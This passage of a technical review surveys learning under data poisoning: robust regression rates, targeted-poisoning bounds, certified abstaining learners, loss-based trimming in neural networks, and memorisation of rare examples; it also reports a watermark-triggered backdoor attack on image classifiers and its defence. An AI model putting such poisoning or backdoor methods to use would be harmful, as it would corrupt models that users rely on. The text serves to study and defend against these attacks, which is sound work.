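- A trimmed mean that discarded 20% worked when there were few bad samples at random places, and failed otherwise. It discards the same share everywhere, whereas the share of poison varies from place to place.
- The Huber version did much better than plain kernel regression against scattered poison, but only somewhat better against concentrated poison.
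- The corrected version did well in all the tests.

The correction requires the learner to know roughly how steep the true function can be and to do the computation on a grid. With 20 grid values per input, two inputs need 400 grid points and ten inputs need about 10¹³. The worst-point guarantee also fails if the samples can become arbitrarily sparse in some region, because the adversary can then attack there, so a query can be unsafe even when it lies well inside the range of the training data.

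These theorems do not cover added points. The cell example suggests the rates would be similar, since the adversary needs about twice as many added points as modified samples to form a majority in a window. But added points can also change how dense the inputs appear.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Moradi, Akbarinodehi and Maddah-Ali (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Nonparametric Regression*, found that the smoothing spline, a standard method without a robust loss, can also withstand some poisoned data. A smoothing spline is the curve that minimises the average squared residual plus λ times the integral of its squared second derivative, so a larger λ gives a smoother curve. They study regression with one input variable and an adversary that can modify q responses but must keep them between −M and M.

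The proof uses the fact that a spline's prediction is a weighted sum of the responses. No single weight exceeds about λ^(−1/4)/N, so q modified responses can move a prediction by at most about Mε/λ^(1/4), where λ^(1/4) acts as the bandwidth. If λ shrinks slowly enough as N grows, both the average and the worst-point error go to zero whenever ε does. No method has an error that vanishes for every smooth function if the adversary controls a constant share of the samples.

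Much of the spline's robustness comes from the limit M on the responses. A plain local average would also be hard for an adversary to shift if no response could exceed M, and a single sample could ruin the spline without that limit. The spline is therefore robust only if the learner can reject impossible responses and M is not much larger than the errors that matter.

Moradi and colleagues prove that the spline's average squared error falls at the best possible rate when up to about N^0.4 samples are modified, or 40 in 10,000. Beyond that, their upper bound is of order ε^(4/3) and their lower bound is of order ε³. At ε = 1% these are 0.002 and 0.000001, so the theory does not rule out much more accurate methods. In simulations with scattered and concentrated poison, the errors fell at about the rates of the upper bounds.

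Li and Neykov (2026), in *Minimaxity in Robust Nonparametric Regression*, allow a stronger adversary, which sees all the data and can replace both inputs and responses. They assume only that the noise has mean zero and bounded variance at every input. For functions with smoothness α (roughly, the number of derivatives that stay bounded) and d inputs, the best possible average squared error is then of order

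N^(−2α/(2α+d)) or ε, whichever is larger

The contamination part of the error is ε, regardless of how smooth the function is or how many inputs there are. It is larger than in Zhao and Wan's result because heavy-tailed noise can hide larger changes. Li and Neykov note that the error can be smaller if the noise is normal.

Their method compares candidate functions in pairs using a version of the trimmed mean, much like the trimmed-mean regression of Oliveira and Resende. Building and comparing all the candidates can take too long to be practical. The guarantee covers only the average squared error, which can be 0.01 even when the error is 1 in a hundredth of the input space and zero elsewhere.

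### Average error and one particular prediction

A low test error therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular prediction is accurate. In the cell example, 20 poisoned points in one cell make every prediction there wrong by 3, but they raise the mean squared error on a clean test set only from about 1.14 to 1.23, including the noise. With 100 test points, the measured error varies by about 0.16 by chance, and there is a 37% chance that none of the points falls in the poisoned cell.

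The average error limits only how many predictions can be badly wrong. If the average squared error of the fitted function is m, at most a share m/a² of the inputs can have an error of a or more. An adversary targeting a particular patient or loan applicant needs a large error at only that one input.

Researchers who work on targeted poisoning study this adversary, mostly for classification, where the response is a label such as 0 or 1. In *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) let the adversary see the test case before it modifies the training data. They assume that some rule in the learner's class classifies every case correctly. Learning remains possible if the share of the data the adversary can modify goes to zero as the sample grows. If that share stays constant, the adversary can push the expected error on the test case towards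 100%, even for linear classifiers.

Gao and colleagues also tested nearest neighbours, logistic regression and two kinds of neural network. Models with high ordinary accuracy, such as convolutional networks, could be more vulnerable to targeted poisoning, possibly because complex models fit individual training points more closely. Two common forms of regularisation did not help.

### The best rates for targeted poisoning

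Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, determined the lowest error a learner can achieve when an adversary modifies a constant share ε of the training points. This error depends on the VC dimension v, the largest number of inputs that the learner's class of rules can label in every possible way. Earlier work had shown that the error is of order vε if some rule in the class is always right. If no rule is perfect, the lowest achievable excess over the best rule's error is of order √(vε), up to logarithmic factors.

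The factor v arises for the same reason that the adversary's points form a majority in the cell example. Suppose there are v separate inputs, each with N/v samples. An adversary that knows the query can make all εN modifications at the queried input, where they amount to a fraction vε of the samples. In the cell example, 20 points equal 2% of all the true samples but 200% of those in one cell.

The square root comes from noisy labels. Suppose there is only one input, its label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the learner has 10,000 labeled copies of it. Even without poison, no learner can be right more than half the time. Suppose the learner predicts the majority label. The number of ones is usually within 100 of 5,000, so an adversary that sees the test label and can change 100 training labels can nearly always make the majority wrong. This raises the error from 50% to about 98%. Every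 deterministic learner has this problem, because at some point a small change in the data switches its prediction.

Random choices by the learner make that switch gradual. Suppose the adversary changes 100 of the 10,000 labels, and the learner draws 100 labels at random and predicts their majority. On average, the draw includes only one changed label, which matters only if the vote is close. If the full sample was evenly split before the changes, the error rises from 50% to about 58%. A larger subsample would be more accurate on clean data, but the adversary could flip its majority more easily.

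This learner fails if the adversary knows which labels it will draw. Chornomaz and colleagues avoid this problem by having the learner compute the probability that the subsample would vote for 1, draw one random number between 0 and 1, and predict 1 if the number is below that probability. In the example, the adversary can lower the probability from 0.50 to 0.42. Knowing the random number helps the adversary only if the number falls between those two values, which happens 8% of the time.

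For general classes of rules, the learner picks a rule at random, favouring those with low training error. More data does not remove the excess error, because for every learner there is a fixed distribution on which the adversary can force an excess error of order √(vε) at infinitely many sample sizes.

The result describes how the error grows, not how large it is in practice. With its explicit constant, the upper bound is below 100% only when vε is less than about four in a million.

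## Can predictions far from the training data be trusted?

A linear model can make a prediction for any input, but errors in its coefficients affect the prediction more the farther the input is from the training points. If the slope is wrong by 0.1, the prediction is wrong by 0.2 at a distance of 2 from the centre of the data and by 1 at a distance of 10.

### From coefficients to predictions

Let e be the fitted coefficients minus the true ones, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the true inputs. Suppose that the inputs are centred, so that each has mean zero, and that the model has no intercept. The prediction at an input x₀ is then off by x₀ᵀe, and the average squared error over inputs from the true process is eᵀΣe. Suppose the square root of that average is at most Δ. Writing x₀ᵀe as the product of Σ^(−1/2)x₀ and Σ^(1/2)e and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

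|x₀ᵀe| ≤ Δ√(x₀ᵀΣ⁻¹x₀)

If the model also has an intercept and Δ covers its error too, the square root becomes √(1 + x₀ᵀΣ⁻¹x₀).

With one input, √(x₀ᵀΣ⁻¹x₀) is the number of standard deviations between x₀ and the centre. With several inputs, it also takes their correlations into account. If two inputs each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.98, the point (1, 1) is at a distance of about 1, but (1, −1) is at a distance of 10, although neither of its values is unusual alone. The two inputs rarely move in opposite directions in the true samples, so those samples contain little information about what happens when they do.

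The prediction error caused by a wrong slope grows with distance from the centre of the training data, which limits how accurate any robust method can be far away. When the input has standard deviation 1 and the contamination fraction is 10%, an adversary can force a slope error of 0.18σ, whatever the method and the number of samples. Ten standard deviations from the centre, this becomes a prediction error of 1.8σ. For exact least trimmed squares (LTS), an adversary can cause a slope error of 0.94σ, which becomes a prediction error of 9.4σ at the same distance.

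With many input variables, the bound can be loose or exact depending on the direction of e. A typical input in d dimensions lies at a distance of about √d, so with 100 variables even an ordinary prediction could be off by 10Δ. Poisoned points can produce this worst case. By the one-point formula, copies of a point with inputs x_c move the least-squares coefficients in the direction (XᵀX)⁻¹x_c, and an error in that direction reaches the bound exactly at x_c. An adversary that wants a large error at one input with a small average error should therefore put its points at that input.

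### The two worked examples

The ten true samples from earlier sections follow the line y = x, with inputs between −2 and 2. The next table gives the size of the error at three inputs for two placements of two poisoned points. The trimmed fit is computed exactly, with h = 10.

| Input | (2, −6), least squares | (2, −6), trimmed | (10, 7), least squares | (10, 7), trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
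| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 11 | 0 | 2.73 | 2.93 |

With the poison at (2, −6), trimming removes all of the error at every distance. With the poison at (10, 7), both fits are almost right at the centre but off by almost 3 at x = 10, where trimming makes the prediction slightly worse.

The bound explains the difference between the rows. The true inputs have variance 2, so the factor at x = 10 is √(1 + 100/2), or about 7.1. The least-squares fit with poison at (10, 7) has a root-mean-square error of only 0.38 at the true inputs, and multiplying this by the factor gives 2.73, the error in the table. This would be hard to notice on a clean test set with inputs between −2 and 2, where the mean squared error, including the noise, rises only from 0.25 to 0.40.

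### What the bound assumes

The bound depends on the covariance of the true inputs, and poisoned points can distort an estimate of it. In the example, two points at x = 10 raise the standard deviation of the inputs from 1.4 to 3.9 and move their mean to 1.7. The input x = 10 then appears to lie 2.1 standard deviations from the centre, when it is really 7.1 away. A learner that used the distorted mean and standard deviation with the correct Δ of 0.38 would calculate a maximum error of 0.89 at x = 10, a third of the real error.

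The linear form must also hold at x₀, and the samples may not show whether it does. Suppose the true function is x + 0.05x². The extra term is only 0.2 at x = 2, less than half the scatter of the true samples, but it is 5 at x = 10. The points at (10, 7) could even be true samples of a function that rises more slowly beyond x = 2. The ten samples near the centre are consistent with the distant points being either true samples or the adversary's additions, so only outside knowledge can settle whether the learner should discard them.

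Assuming that the function is smooth rather than linear is not enough to guarantee accurate predictions far from the training data. In *Online learning of smooth functions on ℝ*, Geneson, Singh and Wang (2026) study a learner that predicts a function's value at one input after another and sees the correct value each time. The data contain no noise or poisoned points. In one version, the integral of the squared slope over the whole line is at most 1. A rise of h over a distance D can add as little as h²/D to this integral, so the function can change by as much as 10 over a distance of 100.

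An adversary that chooses the function and the queries can place each query further out than the last, with gaps of 2, 4, 8 and so on. At every step the function can either stay level or rise by 1, and the learner is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of the two cases, so the adversary can make the total loss grow without limit. If every query must lie within a distance R of an earlier one, however, the best learner can keep its total squared loss to R. Geneson and colleagues also show that in their version of the problem with two or more inputs, the adversary can force unlimited loss even with nearby queries.

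### Robust polynomial fitting

Polynomials can curve but have a fixed form, so a learner can estimate them robustly and extend them beyond the data. In the standard problem, the true function is a polynomial of degree d on the interval from −1 to 1. Each sample is independently an outlier with probability ρ. The other samples lie within σ of the polynomial, so σ here is a bound on the noise, not its standard deviation. The adversary chooses the outliers' responses but not their positions.

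If ρ is one half or more, the samples could come from an equal mixture of two different polynomials, and no method can tell which is the true one. Below one half, the difficulty is computation, because fitting random subsets until one is free of outliers takes polynomial time only if ρ is at most of order (log d)/d. Venkatesan Guruswami and David Zuckerman found a better algorithm in 2016, and Kane, Karmalkar and Price gave one that works for every ρ below one half in *Robust polynomial regression up to the information theoretic limit* (2017). The next table compares the two algorithms. M is the largest absolute value of the true polynomial on the interval, γ is any small positive number, and the sample sizes leave out constants and the dependence on γ.

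| | 2016 algorithm | 2017 algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier probability | Below 1/log d | Below 1/2 |
| Largest error on the interval | Order σ(1 + M/σ)^0.01 | (2 + γ)σ |
| Evenly spread samples | d² times a power of log d | d² |
| Samples concentrated near the ends | d times a power of log d | d log d |

The 2016 algorithm also requires M/σ to be at most a power of d, so it does not cover data whose only errors are outliers.

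The 2017 algorithm combines two simple methods:

1. Divide the interval into pieces that become narrower towards both ends.
2. Fit a polynomial by least absolute deviations, giving each piece a weight equal to its length.
3. Take the median residual in each piece.
4. Find the polynomial whose largest difference from these medians is smallest, and add it to the fit.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

The first fit has a small average error, but its error can have peaks of order d²σ. The medians correct those peaks as long as fewer than half of the points in each piece are outliers. Each round leaves an error of at most (2 + γ)σ plus γ times the previous error. With γ = 0.1 and an initial error of 100σ, the error is at most 12.1σ after one round, 3.3σ after two and 2.4σ after three.

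Kane and colleagues also prove that no method that must return a quadratic can guarantee an error below 1.09σ when the true function is a quadratic, even with unlimited samples and no outliers. *Outlier Robust Multivariate Polynomial Regression* (2024) covers polynomials in several inputs. According to the paper, most work on the problem covers a single input.

*Reconstruction under outliers for Fourier-sparse functions* (2019) reports that if the adversary can choose which samples to corrupt, instead of having them picked at random, the share that any method can withstand falls to order 1/d². This is because a polynomial can change very quickly near the end of an interval. For example, one polynomial of degree 10 stays between −1 and 1 on all but the last 2% of the interval and then rises to 8.4. Suppose σ = 1 and every response is zero, except that half of the samples in the last 2% follow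 the rising polynomial. That polynomial and the zero polynomial then fit the data equally well, with only 1% of the samples corrupted in either case. Any estimate is therefore wrong by at least 4.2 at the end point for one of the two.

An adversary can exploit the same weakness by placing all its added points near one end. The 2017 algorithm's guarantee holds with added points only if the true samples remain a clear majority in every piece.

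Having too few samples causes the same ambiguity, even without outliers. If 50 samples are drawn uniformly at random, there is a 36% chance that none falls in the last 2% of the range. The learner therefore needs about d² samples, or a design that puts more of them near the ends.

### How polynomial errors grow outside the interval

The fitted polynomial minus the true one is itself a polynomial of degree at most d. If it never exceeds δ on the interval, its size outside is limited by the Chebyshev polynomials, which follow the rule

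T₀(x) = 1, T₁(x) = x, Tₙ₊₁(x) = 2xTₙ(x) − Tₙ₋₁(x)

On the interval [−1, 1], the Chebyshev polynomial T_d oscillates, reaching 1 and −1 in turn at d + 1 points. Its magnitude grows quickly outside the interval. An error equal to δT_d therefore has magnitude at most δ on the interval, but δ|T_d(x)| at a point x outside it.

No error polynomial of degree d that stays within δ on the interval can grow faster than δT_d outside it. Suppose one exceeded δ|T_d| in absolute value at some point x₀ outside the interval. Multiplying it by a constant between −1 and 1 would give a polynomial q that equals δT_d at x₀ and stays strictly below δ in absolute value on the interval. Since δT_d alternates between δ and −δ at d + 1 points on the interval, it would cross q between each neighbouring pair, which makes d crossings. Including x₀, the two polynomials would meet at d + 1 points, but two different polynomials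 of degree d can meet at no more than d.

The next table gives the largest possible error as a multiple of δ.

| x | Degree 1 | Degree 3 | Degree 5 | Degree 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 42 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 9 | 62 | 7,564 |
| 2 | 2 | 26 | 362 | 262,087 |

The point x = 2 is only half the interval's width beyond its edge. The 2017 algorithm guarantees an error of about 2σ on the interval, but a polynomial of degree 5 with that error could be wrong by about 724σ at x = 2.

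A flexible model can keep distant poisoned points from affecting predictions near the true samples, but the same flexibility therefore leaves distant predictions almost undetermined. If the true function is linear, a fitted line extrapolates much more safely. Fitting a cubic protects against wrongly assuming a linear form, but at x = 2 the error can grow by a factor of 26, compared with 2 for a line.

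### Abstaining where good rules disagree

In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) study learners that give a guarantee with each prediction and abstain where they can't. Their results concern classification. They assume, as Gao and colleagues do in their work on targeted poisoning, that some rule in the learner's class is always right, and that the adversary knows the test input and can replace a share ε of the N training points.

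For a given training set, the certified region at level ε is the set of inputs on which every rule with a training error of at most ε gives the same label. The learner predicts that label inside the region and abstains outside it. The true rule can be wrong only on training points that the adversary changed, so its training error is also at most ε. Any label the learner predicts is therefore the one the true rule gives.

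This is a stronger guarantee than stability. The certificates that Gao and colleagues studied show that the adversary could not have changed a prediction, which is true even of a learner that always predicts 0.

An adversary can still make the learner abstain. An input stays in the certified region under every attack if all the rules that differ from the true rule on at most 2εN clean samples agree on it. The factor of two is there because the adversary can change half of the samples on which such a rule is wrong, which reduces its training error to ε. No learner can certify more, because if a rule differs from the true rule on 2εN samples and also at the test input, the adversary can relabel half of those samples so that both rules have εN errors and the learner cannot tell which is true.

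In a simple case, 1,000 samples lie on a line, the true label is 1 above some threshold and 0 below it, and ε is 1%. Thresholds up to 20 samples away on either side remain possible, so the learner abstains on about 4% of ordinary inputs. It certifies every input beyond the last sample, at any distance. Distant inputs are safest here because no rule in the class changes its label again further out.

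Linear separators, which split the space with a flat boundary, behave in a similar way. If the boundary passes through the origin, the label depends only on an input's direction, so moving an input further out in the same direction does not change whether the rules agree. For inputs spread evenly over a ball in d dimensions, Balcan and colleagues show that the certified share is at least

1 − π√d(2ε + s)

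where s is a sampling error that shrinks with N. With ε = 1%, s = 0.1% and d = 9, the learner can certify over 80% of inputs. With d = 100 the formula gives 34%, and beyond about 230 dimensions it gives nothing.

To check agreement exactly, the learner must find, for each label, the lowest training error of any rule that gives the test input that label. It can do this by retraining with N + 1 copies of the test input under each label, which forces the rule to fit that input. For linear separators, this retraining is a hard problem when the data contain errors.

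Balcan and colleagues therefore also give a polynomial-time method for a large family of distributions that includes the normal. Here the adversary replaces a random share of the points, which is close to adding points. The method first finds a separator w of length 1 with error of order ε. The true separator must then lie within a distance of order ε from w, so the score wᵀx can be wrong by at most that distance times the length of x. This is the prediction bound from the start of the section for inputs with equal variance in every direction. The method certifies an input if its score is too far from zero for such an error to change the sign.

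The method abstains on a share of inputs of order √d·ε, up to logarithmic factors. It also abstains on inputs several times further from the origin than usual, because it allows the same error in the score for all inputs up to a fixed distance.

### Flexible rules

If the class of rules is flexible enough, two rules can fit the training data perfectly but give the test input different labels, so the learner has to abstain everywhere. Blum and Saless (2025), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, solve this by limiting the complexity of the rules. The user chooses the measure of complexity, such as the number of times the label changes along a line. If the adversary only adds points, and adds at most b of them, the certified region for a complexity c is the set of inputs on which all rules with complexity at most c and at most b training mistakes agree.

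The learner outputs how simple the true rule must be for its answer to hold. In one example, it labels a test point positive. With b = 0, this answer is correct if the true rule changes its label fewer than nine times. With b = 5, the answer is still positive, but it is certain only if the label changes at most once. With b = 7, the learner gives the opposite answer, which is certain only if the label never changes.

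The adversary does best against this learner by adding no points. The learner considers every sufficiently simple rule that makes at most b mistakes on the training data, and an added point can only increase a rule's mistakes. Added points can therefore rule out candidates but not introduce new ones, so the certified region can only stay the same or grow. The learner can abstain even when the data contain no poison, because it must allow for the possibility.

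More samples reduce the share of inputs that cannot be certified. When complexity is the number of label changes c, Blum and Saless prove that about (b + 1)c/s samples are enough to certify all but a share s of inputs against b added points. This bound ignores logarithmic factors and assumes that the label changes are not too close together. For ten added points, four label changes and s = 5%, it gives about 880 samples.

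Another of their measures shows why distance matters for flexible rules. By this measure, a rule is simple at a test input if the nearest change of label is far away. Suppose there are many positive samples at x = 1 and many negative ones at x = −1. At x = 2 the learner predicts "positive", which is guaranteed to be correct if the true label does not change within a distance of 1. At x = 100 it makes the same prediction, but the guarantee requires that the label does not change within a distance of 99.

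The main practical obstacle is computing time, since the general method solves a new optimisation problem for every test input. Blum and Saless give fast algorithms for several measures. For a measure based on the margin between classes, they prove the problem is NP-hard with three or more labels.

### The same idea for a regression line

The argument also applies to regression if the learner knows a limit on the noise. Suppose it knows that every true sample lies within 1 of the true line and that at most two points are poisoned. It can consider every line that passes within 1 of all but at most two of the points. The true line is among them, so the true value at any input lies within the range of their predictions. The next table gives this range for the ten true samples alone and with two poisoned points added.

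| Input | True value | Nothing added | Two at (2, −6) | Two at (10, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 to 3.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 0.8 to 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.5 to 15.5 | 7.5 to 12.5 | 6 to 12.5 |

The ranges are widest when the adversary adds nothing, as in the classification result. When the adversary adds two points at (2, −6), they are so far from the others that no candidate line can fit them, so the remaining ten must be good. Without those two points, the learner must allow for any two of the ten true samples being bad.

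The ranges depend heavily on the assumed noise limit. With a limit of 0.5, which is correct for these samples, y = x is the only line left in all three cases. With any smaller limit, no line qualifies. With the limit of 1, a learner that needs to be within 1 of the true value can predict at x = 0 but must abstain at x = 10 in every case.

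## Does discarding points help neural networks?

A straight line cannot pass through every training point, so poisoned points usually leave large residuals on some of the points. A neural network with more coefficients than training points can fit all of them exactly. When it does, every residual is zero, and a trimmed learner cannot use the residuals to rank the points. It has to rank them earlier in training, while the network still fits some better than others.

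A small linear model shows why this can work. Suppose twelve training points share an input equal to 1, and each also has a private input that is 1 for that point and 0 for the others. Ten are true samples with response 1, and two are poisoned with response −1. The model has 13 coefficients, so it can fit all twelve points. Gradient descent starts with every coefficient at zero and lowers the sum of squares in small steps. The average residual shrinks with training time t like e^(−13t), but the differences between residuals shrink only like e^(−t), because all twelve points move the shared coefficient, while only one point moves each private coefficient.

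| Training time t | Residual of a true sample | Residual of a poisoned point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | −1.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | −1.22 |
| 1 | 0.12 | −0.61 |
| 5 | 0.002 | −0.011 |

Before training, the model's errors are equally large on clean and poisoned points. At t = 0.3 the model has learned what most points have in common, so its errors are larger on the poisoned points. By t = 5 the difference is below 0.01, and random variation in real training could easily hide it.

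For a new ordinary point, whose private inputs are all zero, the fully trained model predicts 8/13, or 0.62, instead of 1. If the learner discards the two poisoned points at t = 0.3 and retrains, the prediction is 10/11, or 0.91.

### Trimming early in training

Shen and Sanghavi saw the same pattern in real networks in 2018. On four kinds of contaminated data, the networks were more accurate on clean samples than on bad ones, especially in the first passes through the data. In the first few rounds, their method therefore stops training early, ranks the points by loss, and starts again from random weights on the points it keeps. It trains fully only in the last rounds.

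They tested it on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, and on 5% of MNIST, which contains handwritten digits. Some labels were wrong, either at random or systematically, with all mislabelled images in a class given the same wrong label. The learner kept a share of the data five percentage points below the share that was correctly labelled, so the method requires a good estimate of how many labels are wrong. The next table shows test accuracy in per cent.

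| Images and wrong labels | Naive training | Trimmed training | Clean samples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10% systematic | 86.6 | 90.0 | 91.7 |
| Photographs, 40% systematic | 62.0 | 81.0 | 90.1 |
| Photographs, 30% random | 73.6 | 88.2 | 90.7 |
| Photographs, 70% random | 49.6 | 64.7 | 85.8 |
| Digits, 40% systematic | 66.7 | 85.0 | 92.4 |
| Digits, 10% random | 92.5 | 92.4 | 93.2 |
| Digits, 30% random | 91.2 | 91.1 | 92.8 |

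With 30% random errors in the photograph labels, trimming recovered about 85% of the lost accuracy. On the digits, the same error rate lowered a naive learner's accuracy by less than two points, and trimming recovered none of that loss. Random errors are spread over nine wrong labels, so each wrong label is far rarer than the right one.

Discarding too much data lowered accuracy. With 70% of the digit labels wrong, naive training reached 80.9% accuracy. Keeping 25% of the data raised this to 84.5%, but keeping 20% gave 80.4% and keeping 15% gave 68.0%. With only 10% of labels wrong, keeping 75% of the data gave 90.3%, about two points worse than naive training.

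The method also worked on unlabelled images. Shen and Sanghavi trained an image generator on a mixture of 70% digits and 30% pictures of clothing. Their measure of how well the network picked out the digits rose from 78% after the first round to 97% after the fifth.

The test closest to deliberate poisoning used backdoors. A backdoored model behaves normally until the input contains a trigger, here a small watermark, and then gives the label the adversary wants. The adversary poisoned 250 of the 50,000 training images, or 5% of one class. The naive networks gave the adversary's label on 96% to 98% of watermarked test images. Trimming 2% of the data reduced this to between 0.1% and 1.3%, and changed ordinary accuracy by at most about half a percentage point. The learner discarded 1,000 images, at least 750 of which were true samples. The defence performed poorly without early stopping.

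In none of these tests did an adversary design its points to have a low loss early in training.

### Poison close to the true data

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* tested that harder case for networks that predict a number. The researchers trained feed-forward networks on the loan and heart disease data and compared TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER with no defence. As with linear models, most of the defences fell short when the poisoned points lay close to the true data. On the loan data, the defences generally helped networks less than they helped linear regression.

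The small model above suggests one reason. A flexible model needs only a small change to fit a point that is already close, so the point's loss is low from the start. Discarding many true samples may also harm a network more, because it has more coefficients to estimate.

BayesClean, the researchers' own defence, filters the points with a Bayesian linear regression before the network trains. It was competitive in most cases, particularly when there was a lot of poison close to the true data. This is encouraging because the filter cannot fit every point, so poisoned points still have residuals under the filter even when the network would fit them exactly. But some gains were negative here too, and the researchers conclude that networks are harder to defend than linear models.

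### Fitting everything

If discarding points is difficult, a learner might fit all of them and rely on its many coefficients to limit the damage. *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data* (Werner, 2026) tested this in simulations of linear regression. When a model has more inputs than training points, many sets of coefficients can fit the data exactly. The study's naive learner picks the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, called the minimum-norm interpolator.

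The basic design has 50 training points and between 5 and 5,000 inputs, of which at most 20 affect the response. Werner contaminated 10%, 25% or 50% of the training points, chosen at random, by adding 100 either to the response or to a tenth of the inputs. The robust methods included Huber regression, Tukey's loss, a robust form of boosting, and sparse least trimmed squares, which keeps half the points and sets many coefficients to zero. Each error is an average over 500 runs on clean test data.

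With contaminated responses, the interpolator's error rose as the number of inputs grew to match the number of training points, and then fell. With 5,000 inputs, it was comparable to the error after training on clean data. Contaminated inputs hardly affected the error. Werner concludes that, with enough inputs, the interpolator predicts better than any of the robust methods.

A standard formula for independent, centred normal inputs shows what lies behind the fall. Let d be the number of inputs, N the number of training points, and B the sum of the squared true coefficients. If q responses are shifted by c, and d is greater than N + 1, the average squared error is

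B(1 − N/d) + qc²/(d − N − 1)

apart from ordinary noise. The first term is the part of the true relation that the model fails to learn, and the second comes from the contamination. B averages 20 in one of the designs. The next table gives both terms when 10% of the responses are contaminated.

| Inputs | Error from what the model fails to learn | Error from contamination |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,020 |
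| 1,000 | 19 | 53 |
| 5,000 | 19.8 | 10 |

Always predicting zero would give an error of 20. With 5,000 inputs, the interpolator has therefore learned almost nothing, and the contamination makes it worse than a constant prediction. A learner that removed only the five shifted points and interpolated the other 45 would have an error of 19.8. By this formula, discarding the right points still helps, so the interpolator can beat a robust method only if that method itself adds error.

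The case with 50% contamination is also hard to interpret, because no method can determine which half of the data is true. Sparse least trimmed squares had an error of about 5,000 there, which is half of 100², as one would expect if it fitted the shifted data in half of the runs.

The interpolator has no protection against larger shifts either. Werner also tested a shift of 10,000 with 200 training points and found clearly larger errors. With 4,000 inputs and 10% contamination, the formula gives about 526,000. That test included only the interpolator and Huber regression, so it doesn't show how trimming would perform, though trimming should find such extreme points easily.

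Contamination also does more harm when it matches a pattern that the inputs share. When Werner gave every input a mean of 5 instead of zero, the interpolator's error with contaminated responses no longer fell to a low level. With a nonzero mean, the inputs together act like an intercept, so if a tenth of the responses are 100 too high, every prediction rises by about 10. This adds 100 to the mean squared error however many inputs there are. Similarly, the prediction of 0.62 from the twelve-point model at the start of the section is wrong mainly because the poison shifts the shared coefficient.

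These simulations also have no adversary. An interpolator passes through every training point, including poisoned ones, so an adversary who knows a future query can control the prediction by adding a point with the same inputs and the desired label.

### Rare true samples

Early trimming uses high loss as a sign of bad data, but a true sample of a rare kind also has a high loss because few other points help the model learn it. In the twelve-point model, a rare true sample with response −1 would have the same residual as a poisoned point throughout training.

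*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains why such samples matter. Feldman divides the data into many small groups, such as birds of one species photographed from one angle. Many groups are so rare that the training set contains only one example of each, and its label can't be inferred from the rest of the data. The learner has to memorise that example to do well on the group. Feldman measures memorisation as how much including an example in the training set raises the probability that the model gives it its training label.

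Suppose a group makes up a share f of the population. It appears exactly once among n samples with probability nf(1 − f)^(n−1). A learner that ignores the example may be wrong on the whole group, which costs up to f. The average size of a group that appears once is therefore

τ = E[f²(1 − f)^(n−1)] / E[f(1 − f)^(n−1)]

where the averages run over the possible group sizes. Feldman proves that each such example the learner fails to fit adds at least τ to its expected error above the best possible.

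One numerical example has 50,000 samples and 50,000 groups, and the frequency of the i-th most common group is proportional to 1/i. Then τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the samples are the only ones from their group. A learner that fits none of these samples has an error about seven percentage points higher than the best learner's, which is about 15% with ten equally common classes.

The learner cannot avoid this problem by memorising only the useful examples. One sample does not show whether its group has a frequency near 1/n and is worth learning, or is so rare that it will hardly ever appear again. For example, suppose 1,000 groups each have a frequency of 1 in 10,000, and the learner draws 10,000 samples. About 368 of the groups will appear exactly once. If the learner discards every isolated sample, it gives up what it could have learned about 3.7% of the population. If an adversary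 adds 368 isolated points, about half of the isolated points are poisoned, and counting them does not show which half.

When a mislabelled example belongs to a large group, the other examples in the group show the right label. Feldman notes that memorising the wrong label is then unnecessary and can be harmful. A learner therefore has more reason to discard a point that disagrees with many similar points than one that merely has a high loss.

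### Evidence on memorised examples

Retraining a network without each example in turn would take far too long. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) showed how to estimate memorisation with much less computation by training on random subsets of the data. They also estimated how much each training example affects accuracy on each test example.

*Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (2023) used a network of 66 million parameters to give every training example a memorisation score, removed the most memorised examples, and retrained both the network and a linear model. As more of these examples were removed, the network's advantage over the linear model shrank slightly, as the theory predicts, because the linear model could not memorise rare examples. Heavy removal made both models much worse, since it also took examples from common groups.

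Memorisation scores alone cannot separate useful rare examples from errors. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, explains that including either kind in the training data strongly affects the model's prediction for that same example. The useful ones also improve the prediction for at least one test example. A learner could use this difference, but it would need trusted test data that include the rare cases.

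How the loss changes during training may also help distinguish unusual but valid samples from noisy ones. *APEX* (2026) cites a 2021 study by D'souza and colleagues that found networks learn the two kinds differently. More data can reduce the uncertainty about unusual samples but not about noisy ones. A single ranking by early loss does not capture this difference.

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far the theory's proofs apply to more typical data sets, and that memorising errors can hurt when there are many of them. But *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features.

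Accuracy is most likely to fall for the people least represented in the data. Feldman uses the theory to explain earlier findings that limiting memorisation can reduce accuracy disproportionately for less frequent subgroups. Those findings come from model compression and from differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can change the model. Private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits, but from 92.8% to 82.7% on house numbers in street photographs. Neither technique is trimming, but a trimmed learner that discards the hardest examples limits memorisation even more directly.

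### Poisoned documents in language models

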